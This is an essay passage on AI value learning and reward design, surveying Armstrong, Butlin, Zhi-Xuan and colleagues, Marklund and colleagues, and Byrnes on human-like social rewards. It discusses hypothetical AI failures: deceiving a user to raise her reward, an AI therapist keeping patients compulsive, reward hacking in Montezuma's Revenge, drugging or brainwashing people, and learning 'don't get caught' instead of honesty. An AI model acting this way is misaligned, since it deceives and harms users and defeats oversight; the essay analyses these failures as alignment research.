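Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's rewards, thinks that many procedures for learning values actually define them. Armstrong's essay *Learning values, or defining them?* compares two questions. One is whether a teapot is orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars, which has an answer even if nobody ever finds it. The other is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Argentina won officially, but Diego Maradona scored one of the goals with his hand. Someone who knows this can still ask whether it was a proper victory, and more facts about the match won't settle the question, because the dispute is about what should count as winning.

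Armstrong thinks human values are usually more like the football match. If an engineer writes a procedure that adds up Maya's wanting, liking and endorsed value, the procedure partly determines what "Maya's values" will mean. When the results look wrong, an engineer who believes in a hidden true reward will try to make the procedure more accurate, whereas one who sees the procedure as a definition will ask whether that definition suits its purpose. Armstrong adds that even if true values exist, nobody has defined them well enough for a procedure to estimate them.

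Some of the questions are still factual, such as whether Maya enjoys her cigarette, and a builder can get the answer wrong. Deciding how much her enjoyment should count involves a choice of definition.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin (2021) suggests judging such a definition by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Butlin applies this test to human reward functions, using a list of things that philosophers have considered good in themselves, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. The result is partly encouraging, because a life with plenty of reward would include food, company and little physical suffering. If progress in learning is also rewarding, it would include knowledge and skill.

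Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism:

- The brain produces its own reward signals, so direct stimulation of the brain might count as a highly rewarding life.
- Nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same thing, a pleasant simulation would score as well as a real life.
- People may have several learning systems with different reward functions, or no reward function at all.

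The first problem arises in Maya's model even without electrodes. Her sympathy reward depends on what she believes about her friend, so an assistant that falsely convinced her that the friend had recovered would raise her reward as much as a real recovery would. Her reward function would therefore be a bad set of instructions for the assistant, although it may explain how she came to care about her friend.

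### Norms for assistants instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. They object that people form their preferences from values and reasons, and that preferences change. Some changes come from learning more, and an assistant could reasonably serve the preferences a person would have if better informed. But an addiction can change a person's preferences without making them better informed. If years of smoking have changed Maya's preferences, a rule to satisfy her preferences doesn't determine whether the assistant should serve the old ones or the new ones.

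Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest starting from what makes a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what somebody wants, so it would ask Maya before planning her evening. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it considers other people, including the friend waiting for a call. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade price against quality.

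Zhi-Xuan and colleagues believe that much existing training already teaches AI systems to meet standards, although engineers describe it as learning preferences. Raters who compare two answers from a chatbot usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally like to receive. Somebody therefore has to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these standards, which would make part of the problem political.

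A broader critique is that alignment researchers rarely say what they mean by values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 87% relied on maximising utility in some way. Only 3% described values "thickly", as part of the social life of the people who hold them, and 91% didn't specify whose values. In some of the papers, other AI systems replaced human raters.

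These figures probably exaggerate how uniform the field is. The researchers found the papers by searching for work citing four influential papers, all closely associated with training AI systems on human comparisons. They acknowledge that this kind of training has utility maximisation built in. The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so newer approaches are missing. Pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences, but only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was thick or thin. The more damaging finding, that most papers don't define values, doesn't depend on the distinction between thick and thin accounts.

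Smart and colleagues would probably object to Maya's model too, because although it defines its terms and represents conflict, it still adds everything up on one scale and locates her values inside her head. They prefer the anthropologist David Graeber's view that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in forms their society recognises. On this view, the call matters partly because of what friends in Maya's society owe each other. That would be a useful addition to the model, but Smart and colleagues don't explain how to use it to make predictions or decide what an assistant should do.

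People who want a model of the individual can reply that norms aren't enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences, and treat this as separate from learning how to help. Suppose Maya's neighbour also smokes after dinner, but has thought about it and has no wish to stop. An assistant applying the same norm to both, to respect a person's considered values, should treat them differently, so it needs to know that Maya has made a resolution and her neighbour hasn't.

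*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* goes further and proposes that AI systems base their understanding of human values on a scientific theory of how evolution shaped behaviour. The essay acknowledges that evolutionary hypotheses are easier to propose than to test. They may also undermine the values they explain. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection has shaped some of our values in ways that give us reason to doubt them. They also think that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. If Maya turned out to have an innate reward for seeing her enemies suffer, knowing this would help an assistant predict her behaviour but wouldn't give it any reason to arrange the suffering.

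### Treating means as ends

An assistant can also mistake a means for an end, as an observer of Miriam's vaccination might. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she loves ice cream but is worried about her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

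Marklund and colleagues show that this mistake can produce the worst possible result, even though an assistant that rewarded useful steps might seem to at least push Alice in the right direction. Their example has three situations, which we can adapt to Maya's piano playing. An ordinary week is worth 0 to her, a week of rehearsal is worth −1, and a week with a recital is worth 20. In any ordinary week, she has a 1 in 15 chance of being invited to play. If she is invited, she has to rehearse for at least a week. She can postpone the recital and rehearse again, but once she has played it she goes back to ordinary weeks.

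Maya's best plan is to rehearse once and then play. A full cycle takes 17 weeks on average and brings her −1 + 20 = 19, or about 1.1 per week. Suppose an assistant sees her choose to rehearse and concludes that rehearsing is worth 2 to her. It then calculates that the same plan brings 22 in 17 weeks, or about 1.3 per week, while postponing the recital forever brings 2 per week. If the assistant manages her diary, it will keep postponing the recital, and she will get −1 every week.

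In this example, any estimate above 1.25 for a week of rehearsal has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as a mixture of reward and value, in which the assistant credits a situation partly with the rewards that come later. With these numbers, a mixture with only about 13% value is enough to ruin Maya's year. They proved that any share of value, however small, can be enough if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities for it are rare enough.

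They also showed how a common training method produces the mistake. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes they judge only the rewards within each clip. If people also consider what each clip will lead to, and every clip lasts a single step, the method learns the value function instead of the reward function. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

The assistant's mistake causes harm because it adds a reward for every week that Maya spends rehearsing, and these rewards accumulate. The potentials in the discussion of fitting don't cause this harm, because they cancel out over a complete course of action.

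Marklund and colleagues expect the problem where the best outcomes are hard to repeat and the steps towards them are easy to repeat but unrewarding in themselves. This happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An AI system trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsions such as constant handwashing. It earns reward whenever a patient resists the urge for a minute. It never asks anybody to resist for longer, because a cured patient would leave and it would earn no more reward from them. An assistant that got credit for every craving Maya resisted would have a similar incentive to keep her craving cigarettes.

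The theorem covers only the example with three situations, and its definition of the mistake is probably too strict to fit real cases exactly. It is still a good reason to ask Maya what she expects from her choices. Background knowledge helps too. In de Font-Reaulx's example of Ben and the anchovies, knowing that Ben hates anchovies would suggest that he picked up the tin by mistake.

A theory of motivation narrows the possibilities. An innate reward for rehearsing is unlikely, so an observer should look for what rehearsing leads to. But evolution has turned some means into ends. Play helps animals learn, yet a child plays for the sake of playing, so an assistant that replaced play with a more efficient lesson would take away something the child values.

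### Giving a machine human-like rewards

So far, we have treated Maya's rewards as something an AI system learns about. An engineer could also use the model to give the system similar rewards of its own. An assistant can understand her hunger without being hungry, but if it had its own sympathy reward, it would be rewarded whenever she felt better and would learn to seek that.

Steven Byrnes has developed this idea furthest. He considers a future AI system that learns from rewards much as he thinks the brain does and becomes at least as capable as people. He expects that the reward functions engineers know how to write would make such a system ruthless. In 2025 he argued that punishing it for lying wouldn't solve the problem, because programmers can punish only the lies they catch, so the training signal would be the same for "don't lie" and "don't get caught". But some people grow up honest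 and kind, so at least one reward function can lead to those traits in the right circumstances. Byrnes called for a new field of research into reward function design, with human social instincts as one place to start.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) would give an AI system the sympathy and approval rewards but leave out the two that make people hostile to enemies. He worries that sympathy alone would favour maximising pleasure, so the system might strap everyone to a table and keep them on heroin, or replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure. He hopes that the approval reward would counteract this by making the system care what people think of it and take pride in respecting their wishes.

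An illustration with invented numbers shows how this might work, and how it might fail:

| What the system does | Maya's pleasure | Her approval beforehand | Her approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps her phone her friend | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Puts her on a drug for life | 10 | −8 | 10 |

With sympathy alone, the system chooses the drug, which scores 10, over helping with the call, which scores 2. If it also counts the approval Maya would give beforehand, it helps with the call, 7 to 2. Multiplying the sympathy reward by more than about 1.6 makes it choose the drug again. Byrnes thinks there must be a range of settings in which sympathy does some good without overwhelming everything else, but says nobody knows where that range lies. If the system instead counts the approval it can expect from Maya after it has altered her mind, it chooses the drug, 20 to 7.

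The approval of an altered Maya is part of Byrnes's worry about power. People may behave well partly because others could catch and shame them. This might not deter a system far more powerful than everyone else, which could get more admiration by brainwashing people than by deserving it. Byrnes answers that pride can motivate people without an audience. He is scrupulous about honesty even when the other person wouldn't mind a lie, which he takes as a sign that he cares about being honest and not only about his reputation. He concludes that some such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions. His evidence is mostly introspection and everyday examples, so it gives little idea of how a machine would behave.

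Byrnes also doubts that praise would be enough to teach honesty, since seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. He prefers to start from something the system would find rewarding anyway. A system that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in doing so itself. He thinks this is how his own honesty developed. He admits that the plan looks convoluted and that he is unsure about parts of the mechanism.

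Another worry is who would count as a person. A machine with detectors for faces and voices, like those Byrnes attributes to the human brainstem, might ignore some people, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He leans towards making it care specifically about people, so that animals would benefit only through people's concern for them. The treatment of animals would then depend on how much people care, and his remark that most people want animals treated well "when it's costless" isn't very reassuring.

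Byrnes warns against "slavishly copying" human social instincts for two reasons. Human rewards operate in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same rewards could produce different behaviour in a machine. These rewards also produce bloodlust and status-seeking in people.

A more basic objection comes from people who expect powerful AI to develop from today's language models. They think engineers should build on the moral ideas these models already have from learning on an enormous amount of human writing, which includes most of what people have said about right and wrong. Some of them would rather give power to a current model such as Claude Opus than to a randomly chosen person. An artificial version of compassion might still help to turn the models' moral ideas into motives. Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, objects to treating a reward function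 as a statement of what a system will want. Turner sees reward as something that strengthens or weakens parts of a system during training, so human-like rewards needn't produce human-like values.

Byrnes accepts that his plan is irrelevant if his assumptions about future AI are wrong. But he thinks his 2025 argument about lying would also apply to language models if most of their abilities came from reinforcement learning instead of human text. The objection from language models is therefore strongest while their abilities still come mainly from human text.
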